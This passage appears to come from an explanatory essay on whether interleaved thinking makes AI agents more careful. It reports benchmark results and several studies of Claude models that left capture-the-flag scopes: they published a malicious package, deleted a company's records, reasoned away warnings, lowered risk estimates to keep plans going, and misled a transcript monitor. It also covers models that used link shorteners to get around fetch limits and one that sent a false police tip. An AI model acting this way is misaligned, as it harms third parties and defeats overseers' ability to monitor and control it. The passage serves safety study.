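With *k* = 1, this is an ordinary success rate. As *k* increases, an agent that follows the policy only some of the time scores lower. An agent with a 57% chance of success on every task would get all five attempts right only 6% of the time.

| Condition | Airline, pass^1 | Retail, pass^1 |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0.370 | 0.783 |
| Extended thinking | About the same as the tool alone | Below 0.812 |
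| "Think" tool alone | Above 0.370, well below 0.570 | 0.812 |
| "Think" tool with a special prompt | 0.570 | Not tested |

In extended thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned after each customer message but not after tool results. The second and third rows therefore compare thinking at two different points, which is the closest this experiment comes to testing interleaving. The timing made little difference on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, the model scored higher with the tool than in extended thinking mode, but only three points higher than with no thinking at all.

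The large airline gain appeared only when Anthropic added a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Anthropic advises that such prompts show the model how to break down complex instructions, what to do in common situations, and how to check that it has all the information it needs. No test combined the prompt with extended thinking or used it without the tool. The prompt may have helped mainly by teaching the model to apply the airline's rules, in which case it might have helped just as much if the model had done its thinking at another point.

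The improvements persisted up to *k* = 5, so the model also became more consistent. A similar tool raised scores on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs, by 1.6% on average. Anthropic found no benefit when the agent made a single call or several parallel ones, or when it had few rules to follow.

In December 2025 Anthropic added a note to its post on the "think" tool, recommending extended thinking instead in most cases. Anthropic said extended thinking now offered similar benefits with better performance, but didn't include a new comparison. By then Claude's newer models could already think between tool calls, which had been the tool's main purpose.

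An agent that breaks the airline's policy fails the task, so the experiment is fair evidence that a model follows the rules it has been given better when it stops to write, with guidance on what to write about. We can't tell from this experiment whether the model would notice a danger that the rules don't cover.

### When thinking replaces checking

Thinking can also make an agent check less. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested small open-weight Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. An orchestrator model planned the work and handed parts of it to sub-agents, which searched the web, ran code or read files. These are the scores with 8-billion-parameter models in every role, as percentages:

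| Which models think | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
| All | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 |

Thinking by the orchestrator raised all four scores and nearly tripled the one on the AIME mathematics problems. The orchestrator could think before every action or not at all, so the scores don't show how much of the gain depended on thinking after seeing results. Żywot and colleagues say that thinking by the sub-agents alone made GAIA performance worse, but their figures show five more correct answers out of 165.

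The orchestrator also made far fewer tool calls when it could think, 1.1 per question instead of 2.7. On AIME it stopped using tools, which is sensible for problems it could solve without them. But it also skipped some calls it needed. In some runs, it reasoned out an answer when it should have used a tool. In others, it worded a search to confirm what it had already concluded, or decided that a source was inaccessible without trying to open it.

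Żywot and colleagues present these as individual cases and don't say how common they were. They also give cases where thinking prevented a mistake. In one, the orchestrator without thinking called a nonexistent video analysis tool 15 times in a row, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it identified that the tool didn't exist and found the answer with one web search.

On these benchmarks, agents gained more from better planning than they lost by skipping checks. That might not be true of an agent with dangerous tools. A skipped search leads to at most one wrong answer, but if the database agent decides from the request alone that the database must be idle, it skips the inspection that could show the database is in use.

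*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tension in coding agents. A model that reasons too little uses tools reactively, repeats calls and explores superficially, while one that reasons too much starts to make assumptions about its environment without testing them and may skip checks it needs.

Their remedy is a prompt that urges the model to use its tools. For Claude models, they found that a numerical target such as "make 50+ tool calls" worked well. Gemini and Grok models often responded to the same prompt by making empty calls until they reached the number, so those models got a general instruction to use tools as much as possible. The empty calls suggest that the number of calls is an unreliable measure of how much an agent checks. For an agent that can delete a database, a developer would want to encourage only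 the calls that look things up.

### Four incidents in which the models could think

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

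The models alternated between reasoning and tool calls for between 10 and 34 hours per run, with nobody stepping in.

| Model | What it wrote about the systems it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software |
| Internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet | Broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognized a real company |
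| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Accessed an outside system and read one person's private information |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

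Its experiments replayed the first three incidents with changes to what the models read or wrote. The models could think in every version, so the experiments don't show whether thinking made them do better or worse. But they help explain why the models acted carelessly even though they could think. A model might never have noticed the danger, it might have noticed the danger and reasoned it away, or its written reasoning might have had little influence on what it did. The evidence supports different explanations for different models.

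#### Questions the models didn't ask

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. But it assumed the company behind the site was part of the exercise, because the exercise's network could reach the site and the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model used its thinking to question who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs.

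The model could recognize that it lacked permission when someone else raised the question. When Anthropic interrupted it to ask whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time. But when Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

Anthropic also tried adding information before the model acted:

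| Information added | Runs in which the model used the company's system | Runs in which it did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The company record made almost no difference, as expected, because the model already believed the company was real. Information about permission made a large difference. So Opus 4.7 mostly respected a prohibition once it saw one, but it almost never considered in its thinking whether there was one. For a model like this, a prompt to identify who authorized each new target might help more than extra time to think.

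The early version of Opus 4.6 never questioned its authorization either, and it raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party in only 1% of its thinking blocks. But it did try to stop after it accidentally made its target unreachable and realized that the task was now impossible. It used a command to abort, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

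The internal research model showed a similar willingness. It had also lost its target partway through, when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. Anthropic replayed this and told the model it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of losing the target. A developer who wants an agent to act on its doubts has to give it a way to stop that the agent doesn't treat as failure.

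#### Warnings the models explained away

Mythos 5 did notice the danger. At action 81, it wrote that a registration page's defenses smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next thinking block, it considered whether this was a simulation and reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated, and continued.

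Interleaved thinking worked as intended up to that last step. The model noticed a surprising result, connected it to its planned action, and recognized that the action might be seriously wrong.

To test how well Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence during the incident, Anthropic showed each tool result separately to a fresh copy of the model. These copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's thinking had clearly labelled only 1% of them that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

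Some of that gap is reasonable, because the original model had read a prompt that ruled out internet access and the fresh copies had not. By Bayes' rule, evidence *E* should change the odds that the internet is real (*R*) as follows:

P(*R* | *E*) / P(not *R* | *E*) = [P(*R*) / P(not *R*)] × [P(*E* | *R*) / P(*E* | not *R*)]

If the prompt justifies starting odds of 1 to 1,000 that the internet is real, and each realistic result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, then ten independent results would bring the odds to about even. Mythos 5 saw many more than ten. But if it assumed that the simulation was a perfect copy, every result would be equally likely either way, and no number of results would change the odds.

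A careful agent that is unsure whether its environment is real would look for a test that a simulation would fail, and Anthropic faults Mythos 5 for never running any systematic tests. The internal research model did run them, but after deliberating over the results for about 50,000 tokens, far more than most agents use on a single decision, it wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. A separate copy of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while the original had labelled only 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

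Raising the effort setting probably would not have fixed this, because the model needed to weigh its evidence more fairly, and longer reasoning also gave it more opportunity to find reasons to continue. Unlike Mythos 5, though, the model admitted at least some bias every time Anthropic raised the issue.

Mythos 5 sometimes adjusted its beliefs to suit its plan. Anthropic paused one replay and asked how likely it was that the target was real, and the model put it at 5%. Anthropic pointed out that the model had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. The model called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. In 56% of exchanges like this, where the model had admitted some chance of real harm, it retreated to saying that there was none. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of them.

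A 5% chance of attacking real people is a good reason to stop, just as a 5% chance that a database is live was a good reason not to delete it. Mythos 5's own estimate already justified stopping, but when someone pointed this out, it usually changed the estimate and kept the plan.

#### Whether the reasoning drove the action

Changing a model's stated beliefs does not always change its actions. Anthropic tested this at action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, by adding evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

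By itself, this suggests that the reasoning was little more than commentary. An experiment on the internal research model suggests the opposite. Anthropic returned to the moment when that model had come across a real company's name, wrote the beginning of its next thinking block for it, and counted how often it backed off within ten turns:

| Beginning of the thinking block | Runs in which the model backed off |
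|---|---|
| Nothing added | 5.5% |
| A neutral statement | 14% |
| A statement that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| A statement that the environment is real | 100% |

Here the written reasoning fully determined what the agents did. This agrees with *Computation, Not Memory*, in which agents followed the reasoning in their context even when the record contradicted it.

The two results can be reconciled, because both models stopped when they were certain that the systems were real and usually continued when they had doubts. The evidence Anthropic gave Mythos 5 at action 67 led the model to write that the systems *might* be real, while the sentence Anthropic gave the internal model was a flat assertion. When Anthropic added a line to a tool result telling Mythos 5 just as flatly that it had reached a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original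 route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

So the third explanation, that the reasoning didn't drive the action, seems too strong for these cases. The reasoning did affect what the models did, but they continued with the task when they only had doubts. That is a serious weakness in an agent, because tool results rarely show clearly that an action will hurt someone. More often they contain something like a recent write from an unfamiliar account, and a model that stops only when it is certain will miss most of the benefit of thinking about such a result.

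Mythos 5's thinking may also have been an incomplete record of its beliefs. It admitted the possibility of real harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that its environment was simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. These descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic regards them as only weak evidence.

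### Why many chances to stop may not add up

An agent that thinks before each of 1,000 actions has 1,000 chances to reconsider. If those chances were independent, even a careless agent would probably stop eventually. The internal research model backed off in 5.5% of replays of ten turns each. If every further stretch of ten turns gave it the same independent chance, the probability that it had stopped after *n* stretches would be

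1 − 0.945ⁿ

This passes 50% at the thirteenth stretch, after about 130 turns, and a model can do a lot of damage in that time. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because the replays started just after the model had seen a real company's name. Anthropic also points out that the decisions may be strongly correlated, so a model that has explained the evidence away once may do so every time and could continue indefinitely.

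An experiment with Mythos 5 suggests that the model's decisions depend on what it has just been doing. Anthropic added a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
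| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns by the model undid more than half of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. This supports the worry that an agent's earlier work can distort its later judgment. But the model could think in every condition, so we can't tell whether thinking strengthened or weakened the effect. The safest assumption for a developer is that a rule in the system prompt affects the model far less at step 40 than the same rule attached to the latest tool result.

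Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm less often as the run continued. When Anthropic paused the run shortly after the model had committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, that share had fallen to about 15%. It dropped to nearly zero after the harness compacted the conversation, around action 870, and stayed there while the model published the package. After a second compaction, around action 1,690, it rose to about 40%. Anthropic doesn't explain the changes after compaction, but they suggest that whether a model acknowledges possible harm can depend on what a summary keeps.

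### Reasoning that misled a monitor

Many companies hope to catch misbehavior by having a second model read an agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and judged the activity harmless. When Anthropic removed the thinking and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

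In the internal research model's case, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident, but probably only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. Hiding the reasoning from monitors would therefore help them catch some incidents but make them miss others. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would be a simple way to catch more incidents, at roughly twice the cost.

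A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards can't stop the actions it flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to the September assessment, Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in these incidents.

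### Similar behavior in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

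The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

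This second finding is the best evidence that a model can recognize a danger without acting on it. It doesn't show whether the model recognized the danger while working or only when asked. Opus 4.7 identified its lack of permission only when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues found the problem particularly prominent in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other companies, so it isn't specific to Anthropic's training.

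They also recommend that evaluators count undesired behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise, a model's claim that a test wasn't real could excuse almost anything it did in the test.

### Working around restrictions

Capture-the-flag exercises instruct a model to attack something, so they may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less dramatic cases from a wider range of tasks. It sorts them into four kinds:

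- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of the model's own web-fetching tool

In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

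A model that works around a limit has almost certainly registered it in some way. When a fetch tool refuses an address and the model submits a shortened version, it has responded to the refusal, but it may have treated the refusal as a technical obstacle, like a broken link, rather than as someone's decision about what it should access. In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the model wrote down the moral objection before dismissing it. In the fetch example, better reasoning after the refusal could help if it included considering why the limit was there.

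The case that drew the most attention occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the web page had no description.

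The instructions had forbidden Haiku 4.5 to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they hadn't ruled out submitting forms, because their author hadn't thought of this case. Interleaved thinking is meant to cover such gaps, but Haiku 4.5 can't think between tool calls, so the incident is no evidence against interleaved thinking. It is also little evidence for it, since nobody has shown that a model that could think after reading the page would have left the form alone.

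### Differences between models that can all think

Anthropic also built simulations based on the incidents and ran eight models through them. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lies outside the permitted scope. In the other, the model has a software, data or server maintenance task that it can't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved:

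| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

All eight models can think between tool calls, yet their rates of severely harmful action range from 12% to 82%. Other differences between the models therefore matter a great deal, whether or not interleaved thinking makes them more careful. The tasks in the second column involved ordinary technical work, which also weakens the argument that the incidents were a product of hacking exercises.

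The rates probably overstate the danger, because the model that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behavior. Also, whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had already written, correctly, that the environment was fake. But that is a weak excuse, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about the real internet.

Anthropic attributes part of the difference to training. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without these tasks, and also penalized that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the omitted tasks made models lazy.

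Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training and continued with a broader set of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.
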